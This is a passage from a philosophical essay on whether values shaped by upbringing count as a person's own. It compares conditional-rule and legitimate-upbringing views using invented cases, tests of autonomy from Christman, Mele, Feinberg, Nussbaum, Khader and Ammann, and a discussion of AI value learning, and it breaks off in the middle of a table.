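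Almost everything in favour of the actual-upbringing view applies to Ernest too. Preaching is his life's project, his friends are in the congregation, and he is glad of the education that gave him both. The Ernest who would have grown up in his aunt's house doesn't exist and has no claim on him. R might still change his mind. If he opposes women's suffrage because of false beliefs about what women can do, better information could correct those beliefs and end his opposition. But Ernest might simply want women to obey, and this desire might remain as strong after he learned every relevant fact, including how the seminary gave it to him. The desire would then be rational by Brandt's test.

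Someone who holds this view can accept this result and add that calling these Ernest's values doesn't oblige anyone to act on them, since the women of New York have values too and outnumber him. This reply is less convincing when the indoctrinated person is also the one harmed. Suppose a woman in the congregation was raised to believe that her own wishes don't matter, and even with full information she wants only to serve her husband. If her good is whatever her actual values support after idealization, then a life of service is good for her. A defender of the view may say that a stranger who overrode her wish on behalf of the woman she might have been would be treating her much as her teachers did. That is a strong reason to let her choose, but it doesn't show that the life she chooses is good for her.

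Someone who holds this view could say instead that the woman's wish to serve isn't really her own. But it came from her actual upbringing, just as the other woman's love of the boat came from hers. To count only the love of the boat, the holder needs a way to tell good upbringings from bad ones, and can't do that by asking which upbringing actually happened, because both did.

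## The view that shared human values are conditional rules

Ernest and his aunt disagree about votes for women, but each might have taken the other's side if given the other's upbringing. If so, they share a tendency to develop certain values after one kind of childhood and different values after another. Holders of the conditional-rule view think "human values" should refer to this shared mapping from upbringings to values. They don't have to say which upbringings are good, because a rule such as "after a dangerous childhood, care more about the group" covers both safe and dangerous childhoods.

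### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin gave an early and extreme example in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). He imagined people who grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees. Unmarried women would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them.

These people would still have a conscience. Darwin thought that any social animal with something like human intelligence would develop one. The animal would remember times when a brief impulse, such as hunger, had overridden its more lasting social instincts, and it would feel bad about giving in. A woman in the hive who spared her brother in a moment of affection would presumably feel guilty afterward.

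According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the example outraged the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe, who rebuked Darwin for treating the bees' brutality as moral. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. Henry Sidgwick objected more gently that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. In terms of the reaction-norm model, Sidgwick, unlike Darwin, expected R to correct some of the hive's effects on the bee's values.

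The example changes both g and e, though. Darwin attributed the workers' hatred of their brothers to natural selection, so the imagined people have the inherited instincts of bees as well as their living conditions. The example supports the idea that one kind of conscience can approve of very different conduct, but it gives no reason to think that a human baby raised in a hive would kill her brothers.

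### Evoked culture

In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described how a single inherited design could produce different cultures. They asked readers to imagine that aliens had replaced every human with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs and selects one based on its location, the date and the time. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song and all those in Beijing another, and a jukebox moved from Rio to Beijing would switch to the local song. This would look like two cultures to an observer, although no jukebox had learned anything from another.

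Tooby and Cosmides called differences of this kind evoked culture. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, give the example of a food shortage. Many people in a community might change their attitude to risk and become keener to conserve food without copying one another, because their minds are similar and they face the same shortage.

The jukebox is a poor model of upbringing in one respect, because it changes its song as soon as it moves. It responds to present circumstances, as a rat's taste for salt does. To model the effects of childhood, it would have to select a song based on its surroundings in its first twenty years and then keep playing that song wherever it went.

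Tooby and Cosmides called the thought experiment unrealistically extreme, and Nettle and Heintz explain why real cultures are more complicated. Experience builds new mental mechanisms as well as triggering old ones. For example, children who learn to read reuse brain circuits that evolved for recognizing objects. People also influence each other, so two communities that differ in some trivial way can have very different traditions a few decades later. Traditions such as writing also change the conditions in which the next generation grows up.

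A simple rule linking danger to how much people value cohesion runs into problems when people influence each other's values. In a toy model, every child adopts the average weight that the village's adults give to cohesion, and adds 0.2 if the village is in danger then. Two villages start at 0.2. One goes through a war, and its children grow up with a weight of 0.4. Later generations grow up in peace but copy the adults around them, so they stay at 0.4. A century later, the two villages are equally safe and everyone in both follows the same rule, yet their values differ. The rule still works as a mapping, but only if e includes the values of the surrounding adults, and therefore the village's history.

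### Moral parameters

The usual comparison is with language. Whether a child learns English or Swahili depends on the people nearby, but all children share the mechanisms that let them learn either. In Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar from around 1980, children are born with principles that have a few open settings, called parameters, and they fix each one from what they hear. One parameter determines whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese.

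Several writers, including Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser, have suggested that moral development works similarly. A shared principle might forbid killing without justification, and children would learn from their culture what counts as a justification and whether the principle covers strangers or only kin.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz rejects this kind of moral nativism, the view that people have an innate capacity specifically for morality. Prinz argues that the supposed universal principles either have so many exceptions that they hardly constrain anyone, or are so vague that they need no innate explanation. Nearly every society limits violence among its members, but it would soon fall apart otherwise, and many societies have celebrated violence against outsiders. Prinz also doubts the comparison with language. Chomsky's case for innate grammar relies on the claim that children hear too little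 evidence to work out the rules by general learning, but children get plenty of moral instruction. Adults punish them, withdraw affection and ask them how they would like it if someone did that to them. Prinz argues that this instruction, together with ordinary emotions and general learning, can explain how people acquire morality.

If Prinz is right, people still have reaction norms for values, since children with the same emotions would learn different things in different homes, but no short list of settings would describe those norms. The parameter model is also weak as an account of shared *values*. If the main rule is "adopt the setting you find around you", which Ernest followed perfectly at the seminary, it has almost no content of its own.

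### A definition of human values with an "if" in it

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong essay about what an AI system should look for if its designers told it to learn human values, is the clearest recent statement of the conditional-rule view. The essay calls CEV too loose because nobody can be sure that the extrapolation would converge, or that it would converge on only one result. It instead defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolved in humans as a social species. These include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, as well as for honesty and fairness. Some serve only a person and their kin, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else.

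The author concedes that evolutionary psychology can't yet list these preferences accurately and that many of its current hypotheses are little more than plausible stories. The proposal only defines what researchers should look for.

On this definition, human values form a partial ordering, meaning that they rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. For example, humanity could die out, live in a free and rather disorderly society, or live in a close-knit and restrictive one. There are six ways to rank these futures. Evolved preferences clearly place extinction last, which rules out four of the six, but they don't rank the two societies against each other, so both remaining rankings are compatible with human values in this sense. Evolved preferences have little or no bearing on questions far removed from anything our ancestors faced, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons.

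The author gives the trade-off between individual rights and group cohesion as an example of an undecided question. A flexible species will tend to form societies that suit their local conditions, so evolved preferences can't determine one answer "without additional environmental context".

In a comment under the essay, the author suggests that if the weight people give to cohesion depended consistently on some feature of their upbringing, such as how much danger society seemed to be in, this dependence might itself be an adaptation. Human values would then include an instruction to give cohesion more weight if society was in danger during one's formative years.

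This conditional adds information that the partial ordering lacks. One way to build a shared ordering is to keep only the rankings that everyone would accept after any upbringing. The invented person from earlier would oppose the restrictive law after a secure childhood and support it after a threatened one, so this method leaves the law unranked. A conditional keeps both verdicts and links each to the childhood that leads to it. With the first method, adding more upbringings can only remove rankings. Someone raised in a doomsday cult might welcome the end of humanity, which would leave even extinction unranked. The author avoids this by asking only for rough agreement among the great majority.

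The author offers the conditional only as a possibility. For it to hold, danger in childhood would have to affect the weight fairly consistently, and the effect would have to be an adaptation. Poor food in childhood reliably makes people shorter, but that may be damage rather than an adaptation, and the same could be true of a lifelong preoccupation with the group. People would also have to share the rule, and a commenter objects that shared genetics produces several blood types and could equally produce several moral types. Twin studies suggest that genes contribute to differences in values. The author leaves open what to do if, say, 2 to 4 percent of people had different evolved preferences.

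### Whether genes could specify such a rule

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that genes specify much less about values than evolutionary psychologists tend to assume. Turner started from a problem in machine learning. Before training an AI system, a programmer who wants it to care about trees can't write code that checks whether it is thinking about trees, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will represent them.

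Turner thinks the same limit applies to genes and brains. The concept of death probably doesn't form in a predictable place, so genes can't prewire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. They could prewire a circuit that responds to cute faces, because it can connect to cells in the retina, whose location is predictable. Some people suggested that concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another. Turner replied that brains develop very differently in people born blind, who still come to care about other people.

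On this account, genes supply fairly simple rewards and a learning process, which produces a person's values through their particular experiences. A child in a dangerous place might come to value the group because neighbours kept protecting them, without inheriting a rule about danger.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this argument would also rule out the evolution of bodily organs. Genes don't locate the spine or the retina in a finished body either, but they build both. A mutation alters an organ slightly and spreads if the altered organ works better, and Miller sees no reason why psychological mechanisms couldn't evolve in the same way. He also noted that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. If genes only set up some basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect heritability to fall.

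Pope answered that the theory was never meant to deny genetic influence, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. The dispute was over how genes influence traits. The proposed limit concerns connections between inherited circuits and learned concepts, so it doesn't apply to spines. Steven Byrnes, who also studies how brains learn, did not find it puzzling that heritability rises with age. A child whose temperament would suit authoritarian politics won't be an authoritarian if they have never heard of such ideas. By adulthood they will have met more people and heard more arguments, and are more likely to have found the ones that appeal to them.

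Miller's reply answers the claim that genes *couldn't* produce a specific response to danger, but it doesn't show that they do. Heritability can't settle the matter, since both sides expect it. A better test would be a case where the two accounts predict different things, such as children who grew up under siege and whose neighbours betrayed them. These children should still give the group more weight if an inherited rule responds to danger as such, but less if children learn to value the group because it protects them.

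This dispute matters for the LessWrong author's definition, which counts only adaptations. If Turner and Pope are right, that definition would cover little more than some simple rewards and the learning process itself. The dispute doesn't affect the definition of human values as the mapping f(g, ·), because a general learning process also turns upbringings into values.

### Which environment to supply

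The mapping alone does not determine how to judge the restrictive law, so people who hold this view have to choose an upbringing to put into the mapping.

The natural choice is the present environment, but this could mean two things. If it means each person's own upbringing, the result is f(g, e*), which is the actual-upbringing view again, along with the Ernest case. If it means today's conditions, the result is what each person would value if they had grown up in them. This implies that the real values of a ninety-year-old woman who grew up in a war are those of someone from a quiet suburb in the 2020s, and it is hard to see why she should accept that.

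Another option is the environment in which human minds evolved. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes it as that of Stone Age hunter-gatherers on the African savannah and the southern coast. The case for using it is that evolved mechanisms did there what they had evolved to do, that it would be the same for everyone, and that no group alive today could tailor it to suit itself.

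But danger must have varied in the ancestral environment, both between bands and over time. A rule that responds to danger could hardly have evolved otherwise, because a fixed weight on cohesion would have served just as well. So we can't use the ancestral environment to decide which half of the rule to apply. A person with a Stone Age upbringing would also have no informed opinion about most of what a modern law covers.

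The LessWrong author doesn't treat ancestral responses as final either. Some evolved tastes fit modern life badly, such as a liking for sugar and fat that leads to diabetes. The author admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle whether an AI system should respect these tastes or replace them with the ones people would have if they had fully evolved for their present surroundings. Societies already handle such cases by letting people take small risks and adding warning labels and social pressure as the stakes rise. For serious mismatches, the author falls back on something like CEV, but for people who had also evolved further, though perhaps only up to a point. This again raises the question of whose upbringing to start from.

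An exchange about tribalism raises the same difficulty. A commenter argues that anyone who derives human values from evolution will end up with loyalty to the tribe, since concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The author agrees that this was true on the savannah, but thinks that in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This applies an old rule to modern conditions. But the commenter points out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now. Modern conditions don't reliably produce concern for all of humanity, and the author's view is closer to what people might conclude after thinking hard about extinction.

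One could also choose an environment deliberately, perhaps because it is healthy or free of propaganda. The chooser then needs a standard for good upbringings, and will have acquired it in their own upbringing. People who grew up under threat, for example, may well think that secure childhoods make children naive.

### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

If human values are a mapping from upbringings to preferences, people can be given what they want either by changing the world to fit their values or by changing how the next generation grows up so that its values fit the world. In an invented example, a government promises every adult the kind of society they want. A free society costs 10 units per person and a restrictive one costs 5. A secure childhood costs 3 and a frightening one costs 1. The government can raise secure children, who will want freedom, for a total of 13, or frightened children,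 who will want restrictions, for a total of 6. Everyone gets what they want under both plans, and the mapping alone gives no reason to prefer the more expensive one.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, raises a related concern about AI systems, which are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. It argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should not cause the illegitimate ones or prevent the legitimate ones.

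A defender of the conditional-rule view can reply that a response to danger would have evolved because the danger was usually real. If the government fakes the danger with false reports of enemies at the border, the children's response is a misfire and needn't count. This reply deals with faked danger, but not with a government that keeps its people in real danger.

I think a better reply is that people from very different backgrounds would hate the idea of someone engineering their wants to save money. If nearly everyone would, the shared partial ordering already ranks the cheap plan below the expensive one. But a thorough enough upbringing might remove this aversion too, much as people sometimes stop wanting an option they have never had. Once a whole generation had grown up without the aversion, the agreement behind the ranking would be gone.

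### Function and authority

Even if everyone agreed on the rule and the environment, they could still ask why anyone should act on the result. Cohesion doesn't necessarily matter more after a dangerous childhood just because valuing it more in response to danger helped people's ancestors survive.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a stronger version of this worry. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to a hypnotist who made someone believe Portland was the capital of Maine. Proponents say selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so we have no good grounds for them. Some philosophers apply the argument to all of morality, and others to particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, think it undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. If eight billion people agree because they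 inherited the same rule, their agreement supports their values no better than agreement among people brainwashed by a dictator would.

The LessWrong author can answer that the proposal is only descriptive. Unless otherwise specified, "should" in the essay means that humans tend to judge in a certain way for evolutionary reasons. A description of what people value can be accurate whether or not those values are justified, so debunking arguments don't refute it. But the author also recommends that AI systems aim at these values, which needs a further argument. The author's argument for this is mostly practical. Philosophers have argued about ethics for millennia without agreeing, whereas scientists can study what humans want.

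That is a reasonable argument for paying attention to what people want, but it doesn't explain why evolved wants should count for more than learned ones. The conviction that slavery is wrong may owe more to the last three centuries of history than to evolution, and few people would give it less weight for that reason.

Another response is to deny that there are independent moral truths that evolved values could fail to match. Dale and Saad discuss Sharon Street's view that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, roughly as facts about etiquette do. Explaining where a table manner came from doesn't refute it, and if Street is right, an evolved rule could likewise have as much authority as any value. But a different course of evolution would then have produced different moral facts. The people in Darwin's hive might really have a duty to kill their brothers, unless, like Sidgwick's superior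 bee, they found a reason for mercy in something else they cared about.

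## The view that only legitimate upbringings count

The woman in Ernest's congregation who wants only to serve her husband seems to have had the wrong sort of upbringing, as do the people in Darwin's hive. The legitimate-upbringing view generalizes this reaction by holding that a person's idealized values, R(f(g, e)), have authority only if the upbringing e belongs to the set E of acceptable upbringings. Values have authority in this sense if they settle what is good for that person, or how far other people should respect their wishes.

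If someone's actual upbringing belongs to E, the rule leaves their values alone. If it doesn't, a holder of the view can give the person's wishes less weight, much as a court may set aside a contract that someone signed while drunk. A bolder option is to replace the person's values with those they would have had after an upbringing in E. But E will normally contain several upbringings, and these can lead to different values. If E excludes only indoctrination, for example, it still contains both the secure childhood and the threatened one. The invented person from earlier would oppose the restrictive law after a secure childhood and support it after a threatened one, so if they were in fact indoctrinated, E doesn't determine which values should replace theirs.

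Either way, the view needs a test for what belongs in E. Philosophers have proposed several that could work, mostly while trying to define when a person is autonomous, meaning governed by their own values.

### Four childhoods

Trying the tests on the same invented people helps. Ruth attended a strict religious school from age five to eighteen. Her teachers punished doubt, and the library held only approved books. At thirty she values obedience above almost everything else.

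Tomas's family often had nothing to eat, and he left school at nine to work. He wants a steady job and enough food. A cousin has offered to pay for evening classes, but Tomas isn't interested.

Hugh's school had its pupils argue about religion and politics and read about many ways of life. He cares a great deal about making up his own mind.

Lena went to a nursery run by psychologists who wanted children to be kind. They used stories, praise and carefully timed rewards, and had refined this method until it worked on almost every child. They didn't tell the children or the parents what they were doing. Lena now gives away a fifth of her income and feels ill at the thought of hurting anyone.

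### How the value came about

In 1991, the political philosopher John Christman proposed a test that looks at the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. Third, the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

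Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, soon pointed out the difficulty that someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught them. They would have resisted the lessons, yet the love of the piano seems to be their own. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* therefore applies the test to the trait instead of the process. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make them disavow it. In Christman's example, a committed revolutionary has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and would reject the cause on learning that this was the only reason for their devotion. By contrast, someone can think their parents were too restrictive and still accept the way they turned out.

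Ruth would say that about her school. But Christman doesn't count reflection if distorting factors guarantee its result, and one of his examples is an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. Ruth therefore fails even though she disavows nothing. Hugh passes, and so does Lena if she would be glad of what the psychologists did when she read their records.

Tomas is harder to classify. If he learned that he stopped wanting things as a boy to spare himself disappointment, he might resent this or think it sensible. His reaction could depend on whether he had just lost his job. Christman conceded in 1993 that such accidents are a general problem for tests that rely on what someone would think in an imaginary situation.

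In Alfred Mele's best-known case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works nearly all the time because she loves philosophy, while Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains why cases of "psychological twins" lead many philosophers to a historical test. Ann and Beth now have matching minds, so if only Ann's values are her own, the difference must lie in how each acquired her values.

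Weimer also suspects that Christman's later test can't handle these cases, because the person's present mind determines how they react to learning about the brainwashing. If the brainwashing was thorough, Beth will be glad that it made her work longer hours.

Mele's own condition avoids this because it directly concerns how the value was acquired. As Weimer reports it, a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, and are practically unable to shed it as a result. These include the capacities to assess and revise one's values, which Beth had and the brainwashers bypassed.

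This condition is easier to apply to adults than to children, because a two-year-old has hardly any such capacities to bypass. A father is therefore not a brainwasher under this condition, whether he teaches a two-year-old to share or to hate the neighbours. The condition starts to matter as the child grows. Ruth's teachers punished her for questioning just as she was becoming able to do it, and if she can no longer shake off the habit of obedience, she probably fails the condition. Hugh's teachers gave him practice at questioning. Lena's nursery deliberately influenced the children without their noticing, so if she can't now give up her kindness, she probably fails too, although she passes Christman's test.

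No one manipulated Tomas, but hunger can change what people want without involving anyone's judgment. Whether his new wants last depends partly on whether his life gets easier.

The two historical tests so far treat upbringings as if they were all clearly good or clearly bad. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) separates brainwashing like Beth's from deceiving, threatening and nudging people. Ordinary parents do a bit of all three, as when a mother says that carrots help you see in the dark, confiscates a phone and puts the fruit bowl where the biscuits used to be.

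Some philosophers deny that history matters at all. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her because she acts from ill will, regardless of who put it there. Talbert contrasts historical tests with Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a vicious dictator, who can't recognize that his own acts are wrong. On Wolf's view, JoJo escapes blame because he can't recognize this now, and his past matters only because it explains why he can't.

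If Talbert is right, an implanted value can belong to a person enough that others can hold them responsible for acting on it. But blame concerns what the altered Beth does to other people, which is a separate question from whether her new values determine what is good for *her*. Her victim could resent her and still think that restoring her old values would be the best thing anyone could do for her.

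Perhaps a value's origin matters less than how it fits with the rest of a person's outlook. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (Noggle 1995) describes a psychologist who kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel an urge to bark whenever he sees a necktie. Jill also wants to bark at people in neckties, but in her culture mourners wear ties and barking is the polite way to greet them. Both urges came from outside, but Jill's expresses respect for the bereaved, while Jack's is unrelated to anything else he cares about. Fit explains why Jack's urge seems alien, but it does not help with Ruth. Obedience fits everything else she believes because her school taught her most of that too.

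### Whether the adult approves

Asking the adults may be the simplest test of legitimacy, though the result depends on what they are asked. All four say they approve of their values, and Ernest would too. All but Tomas also say they approve of their upbringing. He doesn't, because he would never let a child of his go hungry.

This makes the test very easy to pass. Endorsing a value is supposed to make it the person's own, but the same influences may have produced both the value and the endorsement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the problem of origins. Asking whether the person endorses their endorsement only raises the same doubt again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that most replies add conditions on how the reflection takes place or what caused it. Those conditions bring back the historical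 tests.

Endorsement can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when someone rejects an upbringing that still affects them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, describes Bob, who grew up as a Christian and now considers that influence invalid. Bob thinks abortion is wrong and believes this follows from the moral considerations he still accepts, but his Christian upbringing distorts how he adds them up.

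For example, suppose the considerations Bob accepts add up to 4 against abortion and 5 in favour of allowing it. His upbringing adds 2 to the first total without his noticing. He therefore condemns abortion, 6 to 5, although his own standards would lead him to allow it.

The endorsement test matters in Bob's case because it can correct him by his own standards, without anyone else deciding whether Christianity is true. His case also differs from ordinary cases of being unable to change, because he thinks he lost his unwanted desire years ago. Weimer retells Mele's story of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research, later judges it best to stop, and can't. She knows which desire she wants to lose.

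Someone else would therefore have to find the leftover influence. Yudkowsky mentions a disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson about how much to trust Bob's account of his own morals. Trusting such accounts less makes it easier to correct Bob's sums, but it also makes it easier to tell Ruth that she doesn't really believe in obedience.

Parts of Bob's upbringing may also be legitimate even if others aren't. He may have learned to keep promises at the same Sunday school, and still be glad that he did. Christman's approach suits this case well because it has people reflect on their traits one at a time, whereas E includes or excludes whole upbringings. If E excludes Bob's childhood, his promise-keeping loses its authority along with his view of abortion. One could judge individual influences instead, but the effect of one influence can depend on the others. Ruth's schooling might have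 done little harm if her parents had encouraged her to argue at dinner.

### An open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg started from the child's interests. Adults have rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, that small children can't yet use. Feinberg thought others must hold these rights in trust for the child. Parents violate these rights in advance if they leave the child no real choice by the time he or she is old enough to make one.

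One of Feinberg's cases was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Feinberg thought that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. Ruth's school comes close to doing this, and poverty had done it to Tomas by the age of nine. The test counts Tomas's case even though nobody intended it, which is an advantage over tests designed to detect deliberate brainwashing. Hugh's upbringing passes. Lena's does too, unless children have a right to keep open the option of becoming a contented bully.

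No upbringing keeps everything open, though. Concert violinists usually have to start long before they can decide whether they want that career, and the hours of practice use up the time for gymnastics. Even Hugh's school closed off a lifelong, unquestioned faith. He could enter a monastery at forty, but he would already have compared it with the alternatives, and he could no more undo that than Sobel's former stockbroker could have an Amish childhood. To say that Hugh's future is more open than Ruth's, one has to decide which possibilities matter. A defender could say that people find it easier to move from a questioning upbringing to a strict life than the other way round, but that is a claim about how people develop, and it might be false for some of them.

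Feinberg noticed a deeper puzzle: adults need a self to determine their own lives, and they can't have determined that self from nothing. His answer was that children have temperaments and inclinations from early on, which parents can follow or frustrate, and that children gradually play a larger part in shaping themselves. This is sensible, but it helps most with children who show clear inclinations, such as a love of books. Many small children would be equally happy with books or football, so their parents have less to guide them.

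Connie Rosati, who had doubted that an ideal adviser could speak for the actual person, began *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) with the fact that nobody can satisfy all their desires in one life. People have to choose among their desires and rank them, and they have to do it as beings capable of running their own lives. If good preference-formation means becoming able to do this well, an upbringing can be too open as well as too closed. A child who tries forty hobbies and never has to give one up gets little practice at choosing.

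By this standard Hugh probably does well. Ruth has a firm order of priorities but had almost no part in choosing it, and Tomas's resulted from hunger rather than choice. Lena's result depends on whether she can refuse a friend who keeps borrowing money, which isn't part of the open-future test. If she can, her kindness is one aim among others. If she can't, the nursery has left her less able to look after her own life.

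### Grapes out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for theories that measure welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox is no worse off without the grapes, because it has stopped wanting them. Elster called this kind of change in what one wants adaptive preference formation. It happens without the fox's awareness, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

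Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and come to prefer the country will probably still prefer it when a city flat becomes available. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if it could reach them. Tomas fits neither pattern. He turns down the classes even though he could now take them, so his preference did not change when his options did. But he has never tried studying as an adult, so he hasn't learned that he dislikes it. A preference may adapt to poverty in childhood and then become fixed, so its persistence doesn't prove that it was learned.

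In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They showed no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum concluded that a theory of justice can't rely only on whether people say they are satisfied. She listed ten central capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be, including living in good health, playing, and forming and examining a plan of life. She argued that everyone should have each of them up to some threshold.

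A matching test would admit an upbringing to E only if it gives children these capabilities. Tomas's childhood fails on several of them. Hugh passes, and so does Lena, because the test concerns what she can do, not how she came to care about people. Ruth ate well and had close friends, but her school gave her little ability to examine her plan of life, which probably puts her below the threshold. Nussbaum would have no objection if Ruth had that capability and chose the same devout life.

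Critics call this view paternalistic because Tomas says he is content, and the view uses a list of capabilities to dismiss his contentment as a symptom of his upbringing. Nussbaum mainly answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free to use them or not, so someone with plenty of food can still fast. This works well for adults but only partly for children, because nobody can give a child the ability to read while leaving the child free not to learn. Any school has to make children do some things before they can decide whether those things are worth doing.

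Serene Khader developed a more cautious account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to examine it. She argues that people with such preferences often reason well. A woman who eats last may be protecting her standing with in-laws she depends on, and may drop the habit once she has her own income. Khader therefore thinks outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should talk to the person and improve their options, instead of assuming they can't think for themselves.

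This answers much of the charge of paternalism. Khader would help Tomas find secure work, describe the classes properly and then ask him again. If he tries them and still prefers his old evenings, nobody has grounds to insist. Ruth may pass Khader's test even though she fails Nussbaum's, because a life of religious obedience can be compatible with basic flourishing. That would depend on whether obedience deprives her of anything basic, such as medical care or safety from violence.

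Both accounts still need some idea of flourishing, and people disagree about what flourishing is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers prefer accounts of autonomy that don't limit what a person may value, so that someone could autonomously choose even the life of a slave. Others think that an autonomous person must at least value autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if autonomy rules out freely entering a life under someone else's command, the word will apply only to ways of life that are acceptable under a particular theory. Its *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* grants that lives of pure obedience rest on deeply problematic values. It adds that diverse populations disagree about such values, and that tests of endorsement already set fairly strict conditions.

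### A say in the change

Feinberg's answer to his own puzzle relied on the child's growing part in the process. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives a reason to think this part matters. A child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Both would be reasonable developments of the same early feeling. So the adult's values were not already inside the child, and it makes sense to ask how the child came to hold them.

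Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, not according to whether the new values are good. She suggests two criteria. The person should have determined the change to a large degree, and should have been able to slow, stop or redirect it along the way. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches whatever a video platform recommends and becomes obsessed, which Ammann regards as a mixed case. (*Value Malleability* applies the same distinction to the influence of AI systems.)

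She offers these criteria as a starting point and says she still wants to test them against parenting and education. They are hard to apply there because no five-year-old chooses a first school or can leave it. If the criteria apply in full from the start, all four upbringings fail. A milder version would require that children get more say as they become able to use it. Hugh's school meets this standard, but Ruth's doesn't. Tomas couldn't redirect his upbringing, although nobody else was directing it either. Lena had no say, and her parents couldn't act on her behalf because the staff kept the method secret.

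Ammann accepts that her approach will sometimes block changes for the better. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way of backing out. The nursery raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A reader of her essay objected that some changes are acceptable even though nobody can stop them halfway, just as it may be safe to cross a hanging bridge but dangerous to halt in the middle. The test would then be whether the person approves both before and after. Childhood can't be stopped halfway either, but a baby can't approve of it beforehand.

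### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Ruth: strict religious school | Tomas: severe poverty | Hugh: liberal education | Lena: kindness programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person disavow the value? (Christman) | Fails, as her schooling spoils the test | Unclear | Passes | Passes |
| Did it bypass the person's judgment? (Mele) | Probably fails | Depends on whether he is stuck | Passes | Probably fails |
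| Does the adult approve? | Passes | Approves of his values, not his childhood | Passes | Passes |
| Did it leave the future open? (Feinberg) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Does it allow flourishing? (Nussbaum, Khader) | Nussbaum probably no, Khader perhaps | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Did the child have a growing say? (Ammann) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The sharpest disagreement is over Lena. People who care mainly about results will think her upbringing a great success, while those who care about process will be uneasy about the secrecy, even if they value kindness just as much. "Legitimate" can mean that an upbringing wronged no one or that the values it produced have authority, and separating these meanings lets us agree with both sides. The staff may have wronged Lena's parents, and perhaps Lena, by concealing what they did. It doesn't follow that her kindness lacks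 authority, any more than the piano teacher's bad temper spoils the pupil's love of music.

Hugh's school is the only one of the four that passes every test, and it may be the best. But most of the philosophers who devised these tests work at universities that prize independent judgment. Ruth's teachers might instead ask whether an upbringing protects children from temptations they are too young to resist, a test that Ruth's upbringing would pass and Hugh's would fail.

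### Sets that approve of themselves

Whoever selects E has values that came from some upbringing. If they use those values to choose the test, the test may favour upbringings like their own.

One response is to look for a set that passes its own inspection. Let A(e) be the set of upbringings that a person with upbringing e would approve of after whatever reflection R allows. Call E self-endorsing if A(e) = E for every e in E. In other words, everyone with an upbringing in E approves of exactly the upbringings in E. Suppose the four kinds of childhood lead to these approvals:

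| Upbringing e | Approves of, A(e) |
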